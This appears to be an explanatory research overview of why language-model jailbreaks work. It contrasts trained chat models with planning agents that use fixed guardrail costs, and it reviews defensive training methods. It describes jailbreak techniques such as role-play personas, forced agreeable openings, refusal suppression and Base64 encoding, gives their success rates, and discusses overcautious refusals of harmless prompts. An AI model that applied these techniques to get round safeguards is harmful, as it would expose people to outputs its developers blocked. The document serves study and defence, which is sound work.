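# Competing objectives in jailbreaks, and the balance between task cost and guardrail cost in planning agents

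## Language models that refuse and agents that plan

A jailbreak is an input written to make a language model do something its developers trained it to refuse. Language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They are trained both to do what users ask and to refuse harmful requests, and many jailbreaks are worded to make it hard to do both. Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, has proposed a different kind of machine, an agent that plans. Such an agent predicts the results of several possible courses of action, gives each result a score called a cost, and carries out the course with the lowest cost. In LeCun's version, part of the cost is a fixed measure of harm that the user cannot change.

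A language model's developers balance usefulness against safety during training, which leaves the model with a set of tendencies. A planning agent balances the two while it runs, by adding task cost and guardrail cost each time it chooses an action.

### How developers make a chat model

A chat model is a neural network, which consists of many layers of simple processing units joined by a huge number of connections. Each connection has a strength, called a weight or parameter, and training adjusts these weights repeatedly so that the network makes fewer mistakes. The first stage is pretraining. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, developers expose the network to billions or trillions of examples of text and other content over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. For text, the network's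 task is to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it.

Pretraining produces a base model, which has learned grammar, facts and computer code but continues text instead of answering questions. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide to language models for researchers, shows a base model continuing an instruction as if it were a passage of text. A base model asked for a soup recipe may well produce a second request, for a salad, because requests on web pages often come in lists.

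Instruction training changes this. Developers collect instructions together with good responses and train the model to imitate the responses, a step called supervised fine-tuning. *From Tokens To Agents* stresses that this step updates all of the model's weights. The update shifts the next-token probabilities towards text written by someone following an instruction. The model still works by continuing text, with no separate part added for following instructions, but the likeliest continuation of a question is now an answer.

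Imitation is limited because somebody has to write a good response for every kind of request. Judging responses is easier than writing them, so the next step, reinforcement learning from human feedback, relies on people's judgments. People rank several of the model's responses to the same prompt. A second network, the reward model, learns from thousands of these rankings to predict which responses people will prefer. The developers then generate more responses with the language model, score them with the reward model, and adjust the language model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Some developers skip the reward model. *RISA* (2026), a paper on calibrating refusals, describes one such method, direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the language model directly from pairs of better and worse responses.

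Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests or soften its answers to them, using the same methods as the rest of training but different examples. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes the simplest version, in which developers mix ordinary prompts and good answers with harmful prompts and polite refusals. The refusals can be only about one example in twenty. Training then minimises a single measure of error over the whole set, so both kinds of example adjust the same parameters.

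Safety training also uses reinforcement learning, and the judge need not be a person. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on its models of that name, describes a reward that comes from both a reward model built on human preferences and a "critic", a language model that grades each response against a written rubric. Anthropic, which makes Claude, trains towards a "constitution", a long written statement of the values it wants the model to have. In the document it released with its Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models, Anthropic also mentions paid workers who choose between responses and try to provoke bad ones.

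OpenAI used to score a response to an unsafe prompt by whether the model had correctly refused. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) replaces this with a penalty that grows with the severity of an unsafe output, and it rewards responses that stay within policy for being helpful. A model trained this way can learn to give the harmless part of an answer and leave out the rest, instead of only learning when to refuse.

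### Refusals and jailbreaks

A refusal is a response in which the model declines to do what the prompt asks, sometimes with a reason or a safer alternative. Developers want models to refuse some requests but not others. *RISA* notes that too much safety tuning leads models to reject harmless prompts, and a chatbot that refused everything would be safe but useless. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude's Constitution*, go further and write that unhelpfulness is "never trivially 'safe'" from Anthropic's point of view. They want Claude to weigh the good of helping against the risk of harm, and they keep absolute prohibitions for a short list of extreme cases. Developers therefore create the pressure to comply on purpose, because it provides most of the product's value. Safety training has to work against that pressure only for requests the model should refuse.

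*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) defines a jailbreak attempt as submitting a modified version of a prompt that the model has learned to refuse, in the hope of getting an answer to the original. For example, if a model refuses to explain how to open a neighbour's lock, the user might ask for a scene from a heist novel in which an old thief teaches an apprentice how to do it. The attacker in this definition has only a chat window and cannot see the model's weights or training data. Unlike a trick question, which is meant to make the model err, a successful jailbreak gets the model to use an ability it really has.

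Jailbreaking has become harder, but the *International AI Safety Report* finds that users can still sometimes get harmful outputs by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps. The US standards agency NIST advises developers to limit the damage and recover quickly "when, not if, an exploit occurs".

This is so hard to stop partly because pretraining, instruction training and safety training all adjust the same weights. Developers do not write a "refuse this" rule into the model that they could inspect or lock. The weights turn a prompt into probabilities for the next token, and whether the response opens with an apology or the first step of a procedure depends on how everything the model has learned applies to the prompt's wording. The user controls that wording, so the way they phrase a request can make a refusal more or less likely.

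Commercial products do have some safeguards outside the model's weights. A developer can filter the model's inputs or outputs to block harmful text. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for example, have identical weights but different safeguards. Fable 5.1, the version for general release, has extra safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of these for vetted users. A filter may well catch a jailbreak that gets past the model, but it doesn't change the conflict between helping and refusing inside the model.

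### How a planning agent chooses an action

In most writing about AI in 2026, "agent" means a language model with extra software that lets it browse the web, run programs and keep notes while it works towards a goal. Such an agent has whatever its language model has learned about refusing. The planning agent that LeCun has in mind works differently, and engineers have used its basic method to control machines for decades.

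A planning agent has four jobs. First, it estimates the present state of the world from cameras or other sensors. Second, it considers a sequence of actions and predicts the result with a world model. In LeCun and Manyika's published conversation, *Learning Abstractions* (2026), LeCun defines a world model as something that takes the current state of the world and an imagined action, and predicts the state that would follow. The agent predicts the result of a whole sequence by using each predicted state as the starting point for the next action. Third, it computes a cost for the predicted result, a single number that is lower when the result is better. Fourth, its planner searches many candidate sequences for the one with the lowest predicted cost, and the agent acts on what the planner finds.

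LeCun objects that a pure language model does no search of this kind. It produces one token at a time and never compares whole answers before giving one. He grants that some newer systems come closer, because they generate many candidate answers and a second network picks the best.

*LaLa-World* (2026), a paper on world models for robots, gives the example of moving a cup from the hand to a table without hitting nearby objects. The goal is a picture of how the scene should look at the end. The planner draws a batch of random action sequences, and the world model predicts the final state each would produce. Each sequence's score is the squared distance between that predicted state and the goal. The planner then draws a new batch similar to the lowest-scoring sequences, and repeats. An encoder, which is another neural network, turns each picture into a long list of numbers, and the planner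 compares these lists instead of raw images. In *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026), the list covers 256 patches of the image, and the differences across all of them are combined into one number.

The robot in that second paper carries out only the first action of the winning sequence, then looks again and makes a new plan. Control engineers call this model predictive control. It limits the damage from a wrong prediction because if the cup slips a little, the next plan starts from the cup's actual position.

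The task cost measures how far a predicted outcome is from the user's goal. It is the only cost in the *LaLa-World* set-up, so the score depends only on the final state, even though the cup is supposed to avoid the nearby objects. If a glass ended up on its side, the final scene would differ from the goal picture and the cost would rise somewhat. But swinging a cup of hot tea past a child's face on the way to the right spot would add nothing to the cost.

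A guardrail cost fills the gap. A fixed function computes this second number from the predicted outcome to measure how harmful or forbidden that outcome is. For the tea, it might rise steeply as the cup comes near a person. The agent multiplies the guardrail cost by a factor called the guardrail weight, adds the result to the task cost, and looks for the plan with the smallest total. (Engineers often write this weight as λ. It is unrelated to the connection weights inside a neural network.) If the guardrail weight is low, the planner may choose the short route past the child, because the small reduction in task cost outweighs the weighted guardrail cost. With a higher weight, the longer route has the smaller total. If the weight is high enough, the robot may keep hold of the cup whenever anyone is in the room, much as an overcautious chatbot refuses harmless questions.

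### The question of the fixed cost

Does a separate, fixed guardrail cost end the conflict that jailbreaks exploit, or does the conflict come back as a matter of weights?

There is a good case that the competition between objectives that jailbreaks exploit ends in a planning agent. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, calls for systems that are safe "By design, not by fine-tuning", with guardrail terms that nobody can alter in use. A language model uses the same weights to read the user's words and to produce a refusal, so a clever prompt can affect both. In a planning agent, the user supplies a goal, and a separate harm function assigns a guardrail cost to the predicted outcome. If the task involves carrying hot tea near a child, calling the tea a prop in a play doesn't change how close the cup comes to the child's face. As long as the agent predicts that outcome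 correctly, the guardrail cost is the same however the user describes the task.

The argument on the other side is that the planner acts on the sum of the task cost and the guardrail cost, so a large enough saving on one can outweigh a rise in the other. The user picks the goal that the task cost measures. Somebody also has to set the guardrail weight, and fixing the harm function does not settle what that weight should be. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes a configurator module that prepares the rest of the system for each new task, including the part that computes costs, although one component of the cost stays hard-wired. If a user can make a late cup of tea count as a very large cost, the short route past the child may still have the lowest total cost, even though the guardrail function is unchanged.

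## How jailbreaks set helpfulness against safety

In 2023, as users shared ChatGPT jailbreaks on social media, Wei and colleagues proposed two causes for why jailbreaks worked. They named the conflict between helping and refusing "competing objectives" and called the second cause "mismatched generalization". They presented the work as a talk at NeurIPS that year. The models they tested are long out of date, but their explanation is still relevant because developers still build chat models in the same stages.

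Objectives compete when a model's training to continue text and follow instructions conflicts with its training to refuse. Most prompts don't cause this conflict, because a helpful answer is the plausible continuation and there is nothing to refuse. An attacker looks for a prompt where the model can refuse only by producing text that the rest of its training made very unlikely.

### How the wording works

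Many early jailbreaks asked the model to play a character who has no rules. These prompts usually give long, detailed directions for the part, most of them harmless in themselves. Developers penalise models for refusing harmless instructions, so training favours playing along. The prompts also tend to ask the model to put the character's name in front of its reply. In the scripts and novels the model learned from, the words after a character's name are nearly always in that character's voice, so the model gives a low probability to a polite, out-of-character refusal.

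A forced opening, which Wei and colleagues call prefix injection, is simpler. The user asks the model to begin its response with a phrase that sounds like agreement and then carry on with the request. The instruction about the opening looks harmless when the model starts to write, and training favours following it. The opening then becomes part of the text the model is continuing. In the text the model learned from, people who have cheerfully agreed to explain something hardly ever decline in the next sentence, so an explanation is by far the more likely continuation.

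Refusal suppression relies more on instruction following. The user tells the model not to apologize, add disclaimers or use words common in refusals. Following these instructions makes the model less likely to start with the tokens that begin a typical refusal, and most of the alternatives begin an answer. Once the model has started an answer, it tends to finish it, for the same reason as with a forced opening. Asking for only short words can have a similar effect, because developers write their example refusals in a formal, professional style that is hard to keep up without long words.

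### The 2023 tests

In late April and early May 2023, Wei and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. They tried 30 methods, including a plain request with no trick. Their main set had 32 harmful requests, half from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and half adapted from a collection Anthropic had made while probing its models for harmful behaviour. The developers had used similar examples to guide their safety training, which made the set a hard test for the jailbreaks.

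To test whether their methods worked beyond those 32 requests, they had GPT-4 write a larger set and kept the 317 requests that neither GPT-4 nor Claude would answer when asked plainly. They did not look at this set until they had collected the data, and ran only their three strongest methods on it.

The researchers labelled more than 5,500 responses by hand, partly because many came back in code or with errors. They counted a method as successful if the response was harmful and on the topic of the original request. They did not grade accuracy, so a success means the model stopped refusing, but its advice may have been poor.

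The table gives the share of the 32 requests on which each method succeeded.

| Method | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 3% | 0% | 3% |
| Forced opening that sounds like agreement | 22% | 0% | 28% |
| Forced opening with a neutral greeting | 6% | 0% | 3% |
| Refusal suppression | 25% | 16% | 28% |
| Refusal suppression with the rules inverted | 0% | 0% | 0% |
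| Short words and no punctuation | 22% | 25% | 69% |
| Any of 28 methods | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The most informative rows in the table are those with a small change of wording. Telling GPT-4 to open with a phrase of agreement worked on seven of the 32 requests, while telling it to open with a neutral greeting worked on two, which suggests that an instruction about the opening is not enough by itself to distract the model. Refusal suppression worked on eight requests, but on none when its rules were inverted to suggest an apology instead of forbidding one. The inverted rules are not a neutral comparison because they encourage a refusal, but the plain request succeeded only once, so the original rules clearly had an effect. Each request is worth about three percentage points, so the small gaps in the table mean little.

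An attacker who tried the methods in turn until one worked succeeded on every curated request, for all three models. On the 317 held-out requests, at least one of the three strongest methods succeeded 96% of the time on GPT-4 and 99% on Claude. This scoring is generous to the attacker but realistic, because a real user can keep trying.

The results for role-play were more mixed. Wei and colleagues tested four popular role-play prompts from a jailbreak-sharing website, which succeeded on 75%, 53%, 50% and 0% of the requests with GPT-4. According to the paper's text, none of them worked on Claude v1.3, but its tables show that one, which asked for a rant before the forbidden answer, worked on three requests (9%). There was evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude against harmful role-play, and the training seems to have worked.

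The training also seems to have taught Claude to refuse a style of prompt, even when the request was harmless. As a control, the researchers put a harmless question, whose answer was "unicorn", into every jailbreak format, and Claude failed to answer it under two of the four role-play prompts. The training did not carry over to other jailbreak methods, since Claude was as vulnerable as GPT-4 to an attacker who could try them all.

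### Requests that safety training never covered

Mismatched generalization instead occurs because pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model learns abilities that its developers didn't think to include in their examples of refusals. For example, GPT-4 had learned to follow instructions in Base64, a standard way of writing computer data as letters, digits and a few symbols, but its safety training probably contained few or no harmful requests written that way. When Wei and colleagues encoded requests in Base64 and asked for encoded answers, GPT-4 complied with 34% of the curated set.

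In a competing-objectives jailbreak, the model has learned to refuse a type of harmful request, but the prompt's wording makes it more likely to comply than refuse. In mismatched generalization, the prompt looks nothing like the model's safety examples, as with an encoded request, so the model may not apply what it learned about refusing. Developers may fix that particular gap by adding encoded requests to the safety examples, but this does not resolve the conflict between following instructions and refusing.

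A more capable model can be easier to attack in this second way. GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with only 3% of the requests encoded in Base64 because it could not read the encoding well enough, and 91% of its responses were neither a refusal nor a harmful answer. GPT-4 still had trouble with ROT13, a code that replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, but Wei and colleagues guessed that its successor might be able to read it.

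The two causes are sometimes hard to separate. Encoding only the request succeeded 9% of the time on GPT-4 and encoding only the answer 6%, compared with 34% for encoding both. Wei and colleagues think the encoded answer helps because whether a model refuses depends partly on what it has already written, which is also why forced openings work. Their strongest methods exploited both causes. One combined a forced opening, refusal suppression, Base64, style rules and a request for website content, and it succeeded on 94% of the curated requests for GPT-4 and 81% for Claude. These high rates are good evidence that the attacks reinforce each other, but they can't show how much each cause contributed.

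### The trade-off in the training objective

Wei and colleagues trace competing objectives to the quantity that developers maximise in training. Their example is InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022 whose training they take as the basis for GPT-4's. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, give its objective for reinforcement learning. In simplified notation, training makes the average of this sum as large as possible:

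reward − β × ln(new probability ÷ reference probability) + γ × ln(probability of pretraining text)

The reward is the reward model's score for a response. The term with β penalizes the new model for moving away from the reference model, an earlier version of the same language model. If the new model is ten times as likely as the reference model to give a response, the penalty for that response is β times the natural logarithm of 10, or about 2.3β. The term with γ keeps the model good at predicting ordinary web text, which stops it from losing some of its earlier skills. OpenAI set β to 0.02 and γ to 27.8.

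Wei and colleagues describe the penalty as a distance from the base model, which is slightly inaccurate. InstructGPT's penalty measured distance from a reference model that had already been through supervised fine-tuning, so it both continued text fluently and followed instructions. This correction helps their argument, because training then penalises moving away from a model that already has all the habits a jailbreak exploits.

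Developers have good reasons for the penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) explains that a reward model is accurate only for responses similar to those it learned from, so a language model that strays too far from them can get high scores for bad text. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) adds that without the penalty, the best strategy is to give the single highest-scoring response every time, even if the reward model is perfect.

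The effect of the penalty on refusals is easiest to see with only two possible responses to a prompt, complying and refusing. Let p be the probability that the trained model complies, and q the probability that the reference model does. Without the web-text term, training looks for the value of p that maximises

p × r(comply) + (1 − p) × r(refuse) − β × [p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))]

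where r is the reward. At the maximum, a tiny change in p makes no difference to the total, so the derivative with respect to p is zero:

r(comply) − r(refuse) − β × [ln(p/q) − ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))] = 0

Rearranging gives

ln(p/(1 − p)) = ln(q/(1 − q)) + (r(comply) − r(refuse))/β

The odds of complying are the probability of complying divided by the probability of refusing, and the log-odds are their logarithm. The trained model's log-odds of complying equal the reference model's log-odds plus the reward difference divided by β. Rafailov and colleagues give the result for any number of responses. Each response's new probability is its reference probability multiplied by e to the power of its reward divided by β, rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to one.

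Suppose the reference model is equally likely to comply or refuse, so its log-odds of complying are 0, and the reward favours refusing, with a reward difference divided by β of −4. The trained model's log-odds are then −4, and it complies about 2% of the time. If the user rewords the request so that the reference model's odds of complying are 1,000 to 1, the reference log-odds rise to about 6.9. The trained model's log-odds become 2.9, and it complies about 95% of the time, even though the reward favours refusing as much as before. Doubling the reward term to −8 would lower compliance to 25%, but a prompt with reference odds of a million to one would raise it above 99%.

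These numbers are made up for illustration. Real models have a vast number of possible responses, and the reward difference changes with the prompt. But the arithmetic shows how rewording a prompt can defeat a refusal without the reward model scoring the harmful answer any higher. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the penalty in similar terms, as a deterrent to making responses more likely than they were under the reference model.

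InstructGPT's actual value of β was 0.02. Ouyang and colleagues trained the reward model so that the difference between two responses' scores gives the log-odds that a person prefers one to the other. If people preferred refusing to complying 73% of the time, the difference would be 1. Dividing by β gives a reward term of −50, and a prompt would need reference odds of about 5 × 10²¹ to 1 in favor of complying to cancel it. Taken literally, the formula implies that even a mild preference for refusing should make a model almost impossible to jailbreak by changing the reference odds alone.

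*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes, however, that the training algorithms in use only approximate this objective. Developers also stop training long before a model has moved as far as a small β would allow. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping once the model has moved a set distance from its starting point. A trained model can therefore stay much closer to the reference model than the value of β suggests.

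The reward can also shift, because a reward model scores the response together with the prompt and may rate an answer in character above a refusal that ignores the game. InstructGPT's reward favoured complying from the start. Ouyang and colleagues told the people who ranked responses for training to prioritise helpfulness over truthfulness and harmlessness, then reversed this priority in their final evaluations. They write that perhaps the model's greatest limitation is that it usually follows instructions even when doing so could cause real harm. They planned to train later models to refuse such instructions, but warned that these models might also refuse innocent requests, as Claude v1.3 did with the unicorn question.

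Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) raise another problem with the penalty in *Mission Impossible*. The formula multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by a positive number, so if the reference model could produce a harmful answer, training can make that answer extremely rare but cannot rule it out. Korbak and colleagues describe an alternative target that would rule it out by multiplying the probability of forbidden text by zero, although a real network can only approximate that target.

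For each harmful training prompt, Su and colleagues added a sentence asking for an ethical response, but only to the copy that the reference model received. This lowered the reference odds of complying, so the penalty held the new model close to a more cautious starting point. The average attack success rate fell from 42.0% to 37.0% on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests and attacks, and from 28.4% to 20.9% on 100 requests from another set, AdvBench. The model's score on a test of general helpfulness slipped from 6.8 to 6.6. Lowering the reference odds does seem to make attacks less successful, as the formula predicts, but the effect was modest.

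### Why a larger model might not help

Wei and colleagues argued that scale alone would not end the competition, because it comes from the training objective rather than the size of the model or dataset. Training a larger model to maximise the same sum of objectives still involves trading safety against predicting web text and staying close to the earlier model. They also noted that attacks based on the same principles worked on both GPT-3 and GPT-4, although the exact prompts had to change.

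The paper's own results support this only in part. GPT-4 showed almost no improvement over GPT-3.5 Turbo against two of the attacks. Refusal suppression succeeded on 25% of requests, down from 28%, and forced openings on 22%, also down from 28%. Role-play became much less effective, with one prompt's success rate falling from 97% to 50% and another's from 66% to 0%. But GPT-4 also had more safety training, so the comparison can't separate the effects of size and training. It does show that a developer can greatly weaken a particular attack while keeping the same general approach.

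The small value of β is another reason for caution, because an objective that contains a trade-off can still strongly favour one side. Whether jailbreaks survive depends on how strongly the reward favours refusing on unusual prompts and how far training moves the model towards that reward. The form of the objective determines neither, and more computing power could change both. The argument therefore explains why increasing size does not by itself remove the conflict, but it does not prove that the conflict must remain.

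Wei and colleagues suggested that a full solution might mean including human values from the start of pretraining instead of adding them afterwards. They also called for safeguards as capable as the model they protect, since a filter that cannot decode Base64 will let a Base64 request through.

The researchers acknowledged that the main weakness of their evidence was that it was indirect, because OpenAI and Anthropic did not publish the models' weights or training data. They worked out which prompts should succeed if objectives compete, and those prompts did succeed. Other explanations could predict some of the same results. For example, safety training may have included very few refusals that come after an agreeable opening, in which case jailbreaks that force such an opening would be another case of mismatched generalization. The models' responses alone cannot settle which explanation is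 right, and later researchers turned to models whose internals they could examine.

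## Whether training can remove the conflict

By 2026 researchers could train, inspect and edit the weights of many open models. This let them look for the conflict inside a model and test ways of removing it.

### Evidence of the conflict

A reward model determines whether helping or refusing scores higher, so a language model trained on those scores can inherit any confusion in them. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained 54 small reward models on human preference data with separate parts for helpfulness and harmlessness. A third trained on the helpfulness part, a third on the harmlessness part, and a third on both.

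The researchers then checked whether each model gave a higher score to the better of two responses to a prompt. The table shows the results on XSTest, which includes both dangerous prompts and prompts that only sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program.

| Training | Prefers refusing a dangerous prompt | Prefers answering a harmless prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness only | 99% | 6% |
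| Helpfulness only | 12% | 91% |
| Both | 86% | 64% |

The models trained on a single objective had mostly learned to prefer one kind of response whatever the prompt. Models trained on both objectives learned to tell the prompts apart to some extent, but lost a good deal of each skill. On another set of dangerous requests, they preferred the refusal only 42% of the time, compared with 96% for the models trained only on harmlessness.

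To find out why, Tanwar and Atanasova picked out the neurons (the network's simple units) that were most active on each kind of data. About half of the selected neurons were in both groups, compared with 30% expected by chance. Switching off these shared neurons in the models trained on both objectives cut accuracy by 10 percentage points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 on helpfulness tasks. Switching off the unshared ones changed accuracy by about one point at most. They also copied the shared neurons' activity from the single-objective models into the models trained on both. On harmlessness tasks, activity from the helpfulness models and activity from the harmlessness models tended to push the results in opposite directions, but on helpfulness tasks there was hardly any pattern.

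The mixed models' scores were also closer to zero, even when they ranked the right response higher. Unless the developer rescales the scores, a smaller reward difference means a jailbreak can overturn a refusal with a smaller change of wording. However, these were small models from the SmolLM2 and GPT-2 families, and a much larger reward model might learn better when each objective applies.

A similar tension appears in language models that use software tools, even without a jailbreak attempt. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks with simulated tools, in which another language model gives the agent's work one score from 0 to 3 for safety and another for helpfulness. Most of the requests are legitimate but leave something out. In one, the user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of a diabetes drug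 but doesn't give the new dose. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, guessed a dose and changed the patient's record, which earned 3 for helpfulness and 1 for safety. After safety training, it asked the user for the dose, which earned 2 for helpfulness and 3 for safety.

Plaut used direct preference optimisation to train versions of four open models, of 7 to 14 billion parameters, on safety, on helpfulness, on one after the other, or on both at once. Versions that gained more safety lost more helpfulness, in a roughly linear relationship (R² = 0.77). Training on both at once produced results on the same line, so it did not avoid the trade-off. On average, models trained on safety first kept 84% of their safety gain after helpfulness training, while models trained on helpfulness first kept almost none of their helpfulness gain after safety training.

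The tasks themselves don't force a tradeoff between helpfulness and safety, since an agent that looks up the missing information before acting can score 3 on both measures. GPT-5.1 averaged about 2.5 for helpfulness and 2.4 for safety, while Llama 3.1 8B averaged about 2.2 and 1.1 before Plaut's training. So a better model can be both safer and more helpful, and the training data even included GPT-5.1's attempts as examples.

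Joint training may have failed because it used too little data. It had only 2,093 or 3,580 pairs of examples, depending on which model did the scoring, compared with more than 10,000 for each single objective. Plaut also tried only one training method on one benchmark, and could not say what caused the trade-off.

### Recognising harm without refusing

A jailbroken model might fail to notice that a request is harmful, or it might notice and answer anyway. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, examined the internals of four open models to distinguish these cases. They wrote four role-play prompts, including a military intelligence exercise and a historical case analysis, and put harmful requests from two standard sets into each. For every harmful request, they also wrote a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form. The models refused 41.0%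 to 99.4% of the harmful requests without the role-play, but at most 10.4% with it.

At each token of a prompt, a model computes a long list of numbers called its internal state. The researchers used the average difference between the states for harmful requests and those for matching harmless requests to measure how strongly the model represents harm. They measured this over the words of the request and again at the tokens just before the answer begins. A score of 1 means the difference is as large as it was without the role-play.

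When role-play turned a refusal into an answer, the harm score in the later layers of three models was 0.75 to 0.80 at the request but only 0.09 to 0.14 just before the answer. When the models still refused, the score just before the response was 0.26 to 0.30. The models still represented the harm as they processed the request, but little of that signal reached the point where they started to answer.

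The researchers then edited the states. Adding the lost difference back just before the answer restored refusal in up to 100% of cases, and removing it from plain harmful requests stopped refusal in up to 96.8%. Both figures come from the best settings, which the researchers chose using the same requests they tested them on. In later tests on requests they had set aside, they edited the states to undo the effect of the fictional scenario. Harmful answers fell, but refusals of harmless requests rose by 33.5 percentage points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma.

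The study supports one part of the competing-objectives account and revises another. Its results count against the idea that role-play works by hiding the harm from the model, and they fit the claim that much of the effect comes from instructions. Adding a task, rules and output instructions to a fictional scenario raised the rate of harmful answers by 53.7 points on average, while then adding a persona raised it by only 12.4 more.

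Wei and colleagues described a strong tendency to comply outweighing the tendency to refuse when the model answers. But in Chowdhury and colleagues' measurements, the refusal signal is already weak by then, so there is less to outweigh. If the objectives compete, they seem to do so earlier, while the model is still processing the prompt. Chowdhury and colleagues did not measure a rival signal for following instructions, so they can't show that instruction following weakens the refusal. Safety training with too few role-play examples might produce the same pattern, and that would be mismatched generalization.

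The comparison is also flawed because, for the Llama and Qwen models, the plain prompts came with a standard instruction to be a helpful assistant and the role-play prompts did not. Gemma had no such instruction in either case and showed the same pattern, so the instruction is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

### Rewarding the safe part of an answer

OpenAI's safe-completions method, which it used for GPT-5, gives the model a way to be helpful without complying in full. In the first stage, the model learns from examples of three kinds of response: a full answer, a general answer without practical detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, one reward model scores each response for helpfulness and another scores it for safety, both from 0 to 1. The reward is

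helpfulness × safety

A response that seriously breaks the safety policy has a safety score of 0, so it gets no reward however helpful it is. A bare refusal gets little reward because it is unhelpful. Safe alternatives and a clear explanation raise the helpfulness score, so a model that can't give a full answer can still get more reward than it would for a bare refusal.

Multiplying the helpfulness and safety scores does not remove the trade-off for minor violations. Suppose a cautious answer scores 0.5 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.5. A full answer that goes slightly too far might score 1 for helpfulness and 0.6 for safety. Its reward would be 0.6, so training would favour it.

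*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* illustrates the old problem with a question about setting off a pyrotechnic charge remotely. OpenAI's o3 model, which had learned only when to refuse, answered in full when the question was worded as an engineering exercise. It refused when the user asked how to do it, although both versions asked for the same information. GPT-5 declined to give figures even for the engineering version and pointed the user to safety standards and the manufacturer's data.

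OpenAI also compared two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training, using about 9,000 real ChatGPT prompts on sensitive topics. The safe-completions version was safer than the older version on dual-use prompts, which could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and about as safe on the others. Its safe responses to malicious prompts were more helpful by over a point on a four-point scale, and it was slightly more helpful on harmless and dual-use prompts. On prompts about illegal or dangerous activities, human reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completions version's responses safe, against 87% for the older version. They found the safe-completions version more helpful 53% of the time and the older version more helpful 30% of the time.

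The gap between the released models was larger, but they also differed in many ways besides safety training. GPT-5 was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. Its unsafe answers to questions about biological risks were also milder, with 14.7% able to do moderate or serious harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

This is good evidence that safety training can also make a model more helpful. But the prompts came from ordinary use of ChatGPT, so we can infer little from the results about how the model would handle an attacker who keeps rewriting a request until it works.

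### Training refusals to survive a jailbreak

Consistency training uses a model's own refusals to train it against jailbreaks. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) put harmful requests into various jailbreak prompts and kept the cases where the model refused the plain request but answered the jailbreak. They then trained the model to answer each jailbreak with its refusal of the plain request, using only 830 to 1,330 examples per model.

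They also tried training the model's internal states instead of its words, requiring the states at the end of a jailbreak prompt to match those at the end of the plain request. Chowdhury and colleagues later did something similar by restoring the lost harm signal by hand, but training makes the change a permanent part of the weights.

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, focused on answers that have already begun harmfully. They attached the first few words of a harmful answer to a request and trained the model to refuse from there. At the same time, they trained it to make complete harmful answers less likely than the reference model does. A variant of the method gives more weight to words such as "cannot" that turn an answer back into a refusal. Ordinary prompts and answers in the training data help preserve the model's other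 skills.

They argue that direct preference optimisation is worse at this because it only widens the gap between the refusal and the harmful answer. Once the gap is wide enough, the model almost stops learning, even if it still isn't very likely to refuse.

The table shows results before and after training. The refusal results for the two methods come from different prompts, so they can be compared only within a row.

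| Method and model | Attack | Attack success | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency training, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Various jailbreaks | 67.8% to 2.9% | 1.9% to 26.9% |
| Consistency training, Gemma 3 27B | Various jailbreaks | 76.4% to 11.0% | 2.9% to 10.6% |
| Internal-state variant, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Various jailbreaks | 67.8% to 52.2% | 1.9% to 4.8% |
| Weighted dual-objective, Llama-3-8B | Harmful opening already written | 54.7% to 3.4% | 40.9% to 44.0% |
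| Weighted dual-objective, Llama-3-8B | Conversation over several turns | 52.1% to 44.7% | 40.9% to 44.0% |

Consistency training nearly eliminated the jailbreaks on Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the model then refused about a quarter of 105 harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks. The figures are rough because the set was so small. Ordinary users would see far fewer refusals, because few of their prompts look like jailbreaks. Irpan and colleagues expect that the usual remedy, training on harmless prompts that look harmful paired with good answers, would fix most of the problem, but they did not test it. They chose the training settings with a formula that balanced safety and helpfulness, and some other settings gave smaller safety gains with less loss of helpfulness.

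The dual-objective method works very well against the kind of attack it trains for, but much less well against attackers who build up to a request over several turns. The researchers suggest this is because the refusal training included no long conversations. An existing method that disrupts the model's internal states when it produces harmful content showed the opposite pattern on the same Llama model. It cut the success rate of multi-turn attacks to 21.3% but still let through 33.8% of attacks with a harmful opening.

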